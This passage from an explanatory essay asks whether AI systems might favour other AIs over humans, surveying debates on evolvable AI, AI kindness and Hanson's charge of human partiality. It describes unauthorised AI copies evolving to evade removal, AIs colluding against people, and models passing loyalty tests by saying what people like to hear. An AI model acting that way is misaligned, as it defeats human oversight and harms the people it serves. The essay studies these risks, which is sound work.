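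This reply doesn't cover every case. If people reward answers that seem helpful, they select for seeming helpful, even if the AI had no hidden motive at the start. But flattering users doesn't make an AI loyal to other AIs.

### When control leaks

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the debate in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. A 2026 post on the blog The NESS compares the breeder scenario to domestication and describes the ecosystem scenario as much more dangerous. The post also treats breeding as risky, because people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

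The two scenarios may not stay separate. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports a warning that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help AIs escape. Suppose 10,000 unauthorised copies of an AI are running, and ten of them are slightly harder to find. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies and 90% of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply back to 10,000. About half of the copies left after the third clean-up will be evasive. Even control that is 99% effective can therefore select for AIs that evade it, provided that the copies reproduce by themselves and pass on the trait.

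This is a strong reply to the domestication argument, but it explains why AIs might be evasive, not why they would be loyal to one another. An evasive AI might compete with every other AI for computing power.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without supervision could become dangerous. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry's reply to Müller and colleagues in Quillette, argues that this scenario is further off than they suggest. The title of his later reply in a scientific journal calls evolvable AI "not yet" a Darwinian threat. Prior Probability's *Is evolvable AI a threat?* dates that reply to July 2026. Müller and colleagues write only that evolvable AI may soon emerge, so the two sides differ more about timing than about the danger.

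Boudry and Friederich also argue that highly intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. That wouldn't necessarily help humans, because the AIs might select for loyalty to AIs.

### Care for those who can't repay it

Some people spend their lives campaigning for farm animals, which can't repay them and aren't close relatives. These people would be hard to explain if evolution produced only care that spread the carer's genes. Their concern probably comes from capacities that evolved for helping other humans but also respond to suffering animals. An AI's concern for other AIs might extend to humans in the same way. Or AIs might come to care about people while people were still useful to them, and keep caring afterwards.

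Selection might be slow to remove such a habit, which is one explanation for why Argentine ants still help unrelated nestmates. But AI generations could be very short. Hendrycks also suggests that AIs able to edit their own values might drop every value that didn't help them spread, because AIs that kept the others would be outcompeted. This would require competition so intense that AIs had few resources to spend on things they cared about. Most people have not stopped eating meat, so the objection shows that care can reach outsiders, but not that it would protect most of them.

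### How Hendrycks would weaken the pressure

Hendrycks proposes several partial remedies. Developers could train an AI to follow a simulated "parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate component that blocks immoral actions. They could also inspect a model's internal workings for signs of deception. Governments could regulate AI, and countries could cooperate to reduce the pressure to compete. He would also withhold rights from AIs for several decades, so that people remain free to decide which ones spread.

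His boldest proposal is an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people that would stop any single AI from seizing power. It would rely on AIs' ability to cooperate with each other, which he also fears. He admits that it would be catastrophic if the AIs colluded against humans, and he wants the coalition to remain dependent on people.

He also hopes that the danger from AI will unite rival companies and nations. This hope resembles Sumner's claim about common enemies, for which the evidence from people is mixed.

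### What would have to be true

Selection can make AIs loyal to other AIs only if models differ in how they treat AIs and people, and later models inherit those differences. Researchers can already measure the differences, and could test for inheritance by comparing successive releases from the same company.

For competition to favour loyalty, loyal models must also spread more than disloyal ones. Hendrycks offers no measurements of this, and it can't be assumed. Laurito and colleagues found that models prefer AI-written text. If models recommend products with AI-written descriptions, sellers have a reason to use more AI. But the extra business goes to every company that sells AI writing, including those whose models lack the preference. The preference could therefore increase the number of AIs without giving the models that have it any advantage over their rivals.

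People would also have to lose much of their control over which AIs get copied. The signs would include AIs choosing and releasing their own successors, and unauthorised copies that survive attempts to remove them and produce varied descendants. Some researchers are already looking for ways to monitor such changes. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three risk indicators drawn from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

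Parochial altruism in the strict sense would require still more. Groups made up only of AIs would have to compete, and the more cooperative groups would have to replace the others faster than shared code and methods made all the groups alike. Harming outsiders would also have to help a group win while leaving the AIs that did the harm worse off. The competition we can easily observe is between companies, which are still groups of people and AIs together.

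Hendrycks's warning about the risk to people doesn't depend on this last step. He compares our possible future to the position of gorillas. Most people don't want to harm gorillas, but gorillas are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with human goals.

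## Would kindness learned from people include people?

Some people protect gorillas, and AIs that learned this kind of concern from us might protect humans. Writers on AI disagree about whether AIs would learn it and whom it would cover if they did.

### An accident of primate history

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the pessimistic case in 2022 in reply to researchers who hoped that an AI would come to care about others if it developed among them and its training rewarded it for treating them well. One argument for this hope is that ruthless people have not taken over the human population. People are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so real concern for others benefits the person who has it.

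Soares agreed that kindness helped our ancestors to have more children, presumably by making alliances easier. But he pointed to other traits that could also make someone a good ally, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read.

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online supplement, keeps the earlier argument and adds an account of how some people came to care about all of humanity. Together, the two versions run roughly as follows:

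1. Human kindness evolved because it helped our ancestors to find allies and raise children.
2. Other traits can do the same work, so training an AI to cooperate need not make it care about anyone.
3. The kindness people actually have depends on details of primate brains and primate social life.
4. AIs lack those details, so similar training would probably give them different motives.
5. Even among people, concern for all of humanity arose only through unusual turns in cultural history.
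6. An AI that could examine and revise its own motives might discard whatever kindness it had.
7. People should therefore not expect an AI to care about them unless its developers know how to make it care.

There is good evidence that cooperation doesn't require caring. Yamagishi's participants stopped favouring their own group once their payment no longer depended on anyone else, and ants cooperate in huge numbers although nobody has shown that they feel sympathy. An AI could therefore cooperate reliably without caring about anyone, but we can't infer from this how often training would produce such an AI.

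The claim about primate brains rests on a guess about empathy. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that our ancestors needed to predict one another, and that each could use its own brain as a model because their brains were so similar. On their account, people come to feel some of what they imagine others feeling, which is why they wince when they see a rock land on someone's toe. An AI has no nerves that signal pain, so it can't use itself as a model and must learn about human pain from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this story is oversimplified.

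Leakage of this kind might not last in people. In 2023 Beren Millidge argued that empathy is a by-product of how mammals learn. On his account, a brain that learns to value its own happiness also puts some value on the similar idea of someone else's, and evolution often then narrows this empathy to exclude rivals and outsiders. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, disagreed in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). A child who likes tofu, he argued, may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but the first bite shows whether that's right. In the same way, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, then learn that watching a hug doesn't feel like anything.

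If Byrnes is right, sympathy lasts only because a specific mechanism stops the brain from correcting the mistake. An AI would then be less likely to develop sympathy by luck, but developers could look for that mechanism and copy it. Byrnes read Millidge's reply as allowing for such a mechanism.

The historical claim is harder to assess. Yudkowsky and Soares write that chimpanzees are "not very universalist" and that many early human societies weren't either. They credit the Christian belief that all people are equal before God with helping to end slavery, and they doubt that anyone has properly tested whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without such a religion. But Christian societies kept slaves for centuries, so the belief was not enough to end slavery on its own. The Mohists of ancient China taught concern for everyone well before Christianity, though they too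 appealed to Heaven. Universal concern has therefore arisen more than once, but two religious examples don't show that it would arise without religion. Bonobos sometimes help members of other groups without any doctrine, but this is much narrower than concern for everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens with even narrower sympathies. Some, who were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups, might track kinship exactly and help only relatives. Others, as closely related as the ants in a colony, might never need a general feeling of friendship that could spread to strangers. Real ants are less exact about kinship, as the captured honeypot ants show.

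Self-examination could either widen an AI's kindness or eliminate it. Soares gives the example of a person who enjoys mocking the out-group but has a faint doubt about it. After thinking it over, the person stops, even though the pleasure is stronger than the doubt, and becomes kinder. He also imagines an AI that is kind only to people in front of its camera. When it notices the inconsistency, it might extend its kindness to everyone or drop it altogether, and small differences in how it reasons could determine which. An AI that already valued kindness for its own sake would have a reason to protect it while revising its other motives.

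### Would a little kindness be enough?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares agreed that the horses that remain after machines took over their work are alive because some people like having them around. He wrote that an AI that felt the same way about humans wouldn't kill them, but that nobody knows how to make an AI care in that way.

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led OpenAI's research on making language models do what people want, replied to Soares in 2023 that AIs might well care a little. He measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. People kill cows to serve other goals, but they also care slightly about what the cows want. Christiano thought humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on weak agents of some kind.

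Even a very small share of an AI's resources could make a great difference to people. If an AI captured all the Sun's energy, a trillionth of it would be about 20 times what humanity uses today. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to Christiano about 90% sure that an AI would be even less kind than that. He thought this was far too confident, because humans, the only highly intelligent species we know, are at least a million times kinder.

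Christiano also used Yudkowsky's own explanation of human kindness against him. Yudkowsky had named about ten things that encouraged kindness in people, such as trading favours, living among allies and using empathy to predict others. If each adds a little, kindness doesn't require one rare combination, and other minds may become kind for different reasons. Language models, for instance, imitate people who are often kind, and their training rewards them for treating people well.

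He conceded that an AI would lose its kindness if training went on long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap. He also thought that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, so he was disputing only the claim that it almost certainly would. There is no sign that he has changed his view since.

His argument works best for a population with many different values. In a human society, some people will care about cows even if most don't. If the most powerful AIs were all copies of one model, they would all share any gap in its concern.

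Soares replied that even an AI that cared about weaker agents could treat them badly. It might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people benefited. It might also use its resources for something close to what people want but that it liked better. Soares said that if he met a young alien species, he would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than simply fulfil its desires. He accepted that a trillionth of an AI's resources, used in just the right way, could give people a good future.

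His main view hasn't changed. The 2025 supplement answers the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." It adds that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it could be acting that way for many different reasons.

When the debate resumed in 2024, one participant objected that Christiano had overestimated people. The participant argued that human kindness depends on whom someone counts as part of the in-group, and that people have often shown none to outsiders. Gandhi rejected violence against enemies, Hitler ordered genocide, and millions of ordinary people followed each of them. An AI that learned to imitate people could learn to act like either man. Another participant pointed out that people spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs than on animal rights, so a stronger desire can easily outweigh a little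 kindness.

The objection is right that kindness can disappear, but in experiments people usually favour their own group only mildly and still cooperate with outsiders. An AI that learned from human behaviour could learn this mild favouritism or complete indifference, depending partly on what makes people shift from one to the other.

### Sympathy with a friend-or-enemy switch

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a mechanism for this change, a hypothetical brain circuit that produces both compassion and spite. When a person notices or thinks about someone else, the brain briefly estimates how the other person feels, using what it has learned from its own feelings. A "friend vs enemy" setting then determines whether the other person's pleasure feels good or bad, and the importance of the encounter determines how strongly.

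A simplified formula captures the idea:

reward = importance × setting × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose the other person's pain counts as −5 and the encounter has an importance of 2. If the setting is +1, for a friend, the reward is −10 and the observer suffers too. Changing the setting to −1, for an enemy, makes the reward +10, so the observer enjoys seeing the pain despite understanding it just as well.

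In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes develops this into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is thinking about the observer:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting friends to think well of oneself |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

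Other instincts control the friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes suggests that good experiences with someone, such as being fed when hungry, shift it towards "friend", so an outsider isn't automatically an enemy. This fits the finding that most people won't pay just to hurt a group they have no quarrel with.

Byrnes calls the circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he doesn't know exactly which neurons would set the switch. He thinks rats may have the half of the circuit that produces compassion, because they free trapped rats they feel friendly towards. But in 2024 he found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to make a hated rat suffer. His later work keeps the theory and expands it.

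*Social drives 1* describes five ways sympathy can fail, and hostility is only one of them. A person may not be thinking about the sufferer at all. They may see the sufferer without registering a fellow person, perhaps because they notice a deformity instead of a face. They may see the sufferer as an enemy. They may consider the sufferer unimportant, which weakens sympathy without removing it. Or they may wrongly believe the sufferer is doing fine.

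Sympathy itself gives people a motive to let these failures happen. Watching another person suffer is unpleasant, and people can relieve that feeling by helping, by looking away, or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, is less than a person, doesn't matter or isn't really suffering. Byrnes thinks all of these happen. Approval Reward is one thing that holds people back, because they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

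If this account is right, someone can lose sympathy for outsiders without ever hating them. The same could happen to an AI that had something like sympathy but dealt with people mainly as entries in a database.

### Building kindness without spite

Byrnes studies these drives to find out whether developers could copy the useful ones. The AI he has in mind is hypothetical and would learn much as a human brain does, with built-in rewards that its programmers choose. Today's language models work differently, so his proposals don't apply to them directly.

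In 2026 he proposed giving such an AI versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leaving out the two rewards that involve enemies. In his view, compassion and spite share a circuit in people, but an engineer could build one without the other. Even if evolution linked care and hostility in humans, the link may not be necessary in every mind.

Removing spite wouldn't settle whom the AI cared about. Byrnes thinks that people are born with detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, and that learning extends sympathy from there. If an AI's detectors were too narrow, it might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. If they were too broad, it might spend resources that people needed on the welfare of teddy bears. He would use ordinary image and speech recognition to direct the AI's sympathy towards people. He leans towards leaving animals out and relying on the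 AI to treat them well because people want it to. The AI's sympathy would then be parochial by design, with humans as the in-group.

Unrestrained sympathy can also be dangerous. An AI that wanted only for people to feel good might keep everyone permanently drugged. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AI respect what people want and take pride in its good conduct. He thinks this pride could survive even if the AI became too powerful for anyone to punish, but only if developers got the details right. He expects the arrival of brain-like AI to end badly and thinks an uncertain plan is better than none.

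### Three ways to learn kindness from text

Even if a language model learns something like kindness from what people have written, it could learn three different lessons from the same text about whom to care for.

A model might adopt the viewpoint of the people whose writing it learned from. Nearly everyone who has written "we" was human, so a model that kept their viewpoint would treat people as its own group. The fostered rats helped the strain they grew up with more often than their own strain, which shows that upbringing can matter more than the strain an animal is born into. But the rats lived with their companions, while a model only reads about people. Human writers also usually use "we" to mean a family, a firm, a party or a nation, and seldom all of humanity, so a model that shared their viewpoint might favour some people over others.

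A model might instead learn that everyone favours their own kind, and apply that rule to itself. Human writing is full of examples, from war memoirs to football reports. Developers usually train a model to describe itself as an AI. If it applied the rule to that description, its in-group would be other AIs, and the loyalty it had learned from people would exclude people.

A model might instead learn the ideal that many people profess, that everyone's welfare counts. People often state this ideal more generously than they practise it, but text records both, and developers can give the statements extra weight in training. A model that took the ideal seriously would care about people, but not only about people. If AIs also had welfare and every individual counted equally, eight billion people living alongside 72 billion AIs would have a tenth of the total weight. People's welfare would count,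 but they could still lose most conflicts of interest.

A single model could also switch between these lessons. Before developers train a language model to act as an assistant, it can continue a text in the voice of a saint or a bigot, depending on how the text begins. That training makes some voices much more likely than others but may not remove the rest.

### How to tell them apart

The three lessons lead to different choices, so researchers could test for them. The table shows what each one predicts.

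| Test | Adopts the writers' viewpoint | Favours its own kind | Follows the universal ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that it is an AI, then that it is a person, and have it divide a benefit between an AI and a person | Favours the person both times | Favours the AI, then the person | Gives equal weight to equal welfare both times |
| Tell it that it is an AI and have it choose between helping a person and an animal | Favours the person because they are human | Has no loyalty to either | Compares how much each would suffer |
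| Train a second model on text without statements of the universal ideal | Little change | Little change | Concern becomes narrower |

Researchers would need to run these tests before and after developers train a model to be helpful, because that training rewards treating people well and could by itself make the model favour people, whichever lesson it had learned from the text. Researchers would also need tasks that don't look like tests of loyalty, in which helping one side uses up something the model needs for its own goal. Otherwise a model could pass by repeating what people like to hear.

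Existing experiments don't settle this. Wang and colleagues' simulated pupils treated supposed humans even-handedly, which counts against a simple rule of favouring one's own kind, unless the agents were only playing the part of schoolchildren. GPT-4o preferred its own wellbeing to that of some people, which looks more like that rule, but neither the rule nor the universal ideal explains why it valued lives so differently between countries.

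Competition among AIs could later favour one lesson about whom to care about over the others, whatever models had learned from human text. Testing whom one model cared about would therefore not be enough to predict whom its successors would care about.

### Is fear of AI itself parochial?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the people who fear AI are the parochial ones. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he wrote that frightened people often unite against a group by calling it dangerously different from themselves. He argued that most people now say they disapprove of this, but that treating AIs this way is becoming respectable.

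Hanson invited more than a dozen people with a wide range of views on AI risk to discuss it with him. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written no later than January 2024, he concluded that the best single explanation for their disagreement was how strongly each person sided with humans against AIs. In the undated *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, he treats AIs more as heirs than as a rival group, calling them our "mind children" and expecting their descendants to inherit humour, love, law and much else from us.

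The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered the charge in a January 2024 essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, where he reconstructs it in three steps. First, people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, seize power or pursue worthless goals. Second, AIs are no more likely to do these things. Third, the extra fear must therefore be partiality towards one's own kind.

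Carlsmith accepts that partiality is a danger and that people may treat AIs terribly. But he points out that many of those most worried about AI, including Yudkowsky, care about the welfare of any AI that can feel. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (2025), where they say they hold broad cosmopolitan values, which they expect AIs won't fulfil, and they call this a tragedy. Carlsmith also argues that fear of a difference can be reasonable rather than prejudiced, as when someone learns that a neighbour likes to murder people.

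The dispute therefore depends on whether AIs would be no more dangerous than future humans. Hanson expects them to think much like people because they will have to fit into human jobs, and he expects law and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith replies that fitting into the economy doesn't require human values, and that the law may not restrain AIs once they hold most of the power. His reply leaves Hanson's conclusion unproved, but it doesn't show that AIs will be dangerous.

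Hanson also argues that future humans would differ from us more than we like to think. Human values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and he thinks this happened mostly through competition and chance, not better reasoning. He asks why people who accept that their descendants' values will drift should insist on controlling the values of AIs. Carlsmith answers that if the drift would lead to a future that horrified us even after careful thought, we would have a reason to influence our descendants too. But he finds the idea of controlling future minds uncomfortable and thinks Hanson is right to raise it. Neither man appears to have withdrawn his position.

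One test for partiality would be to ask people how much they would fear a group of humans with the same power as an AI and equally uncertain motives. If they would be just as afraid, the danger explains their fear. If they would be much less afraid, they may be showing favouritism, or they may have good reasons to trust human motives more.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised another of Hanson's arguments, that clever people could unite against everyone else but don't because they don't see themselves as a group. AIs may not see themselves as one either, and future conflicts might set some people and AIs against other people and AIs. But AIs could leave people out without being loyal to each other. Another reader replied that the result might look much the same to us unless many of the AIs were reliably on our side.
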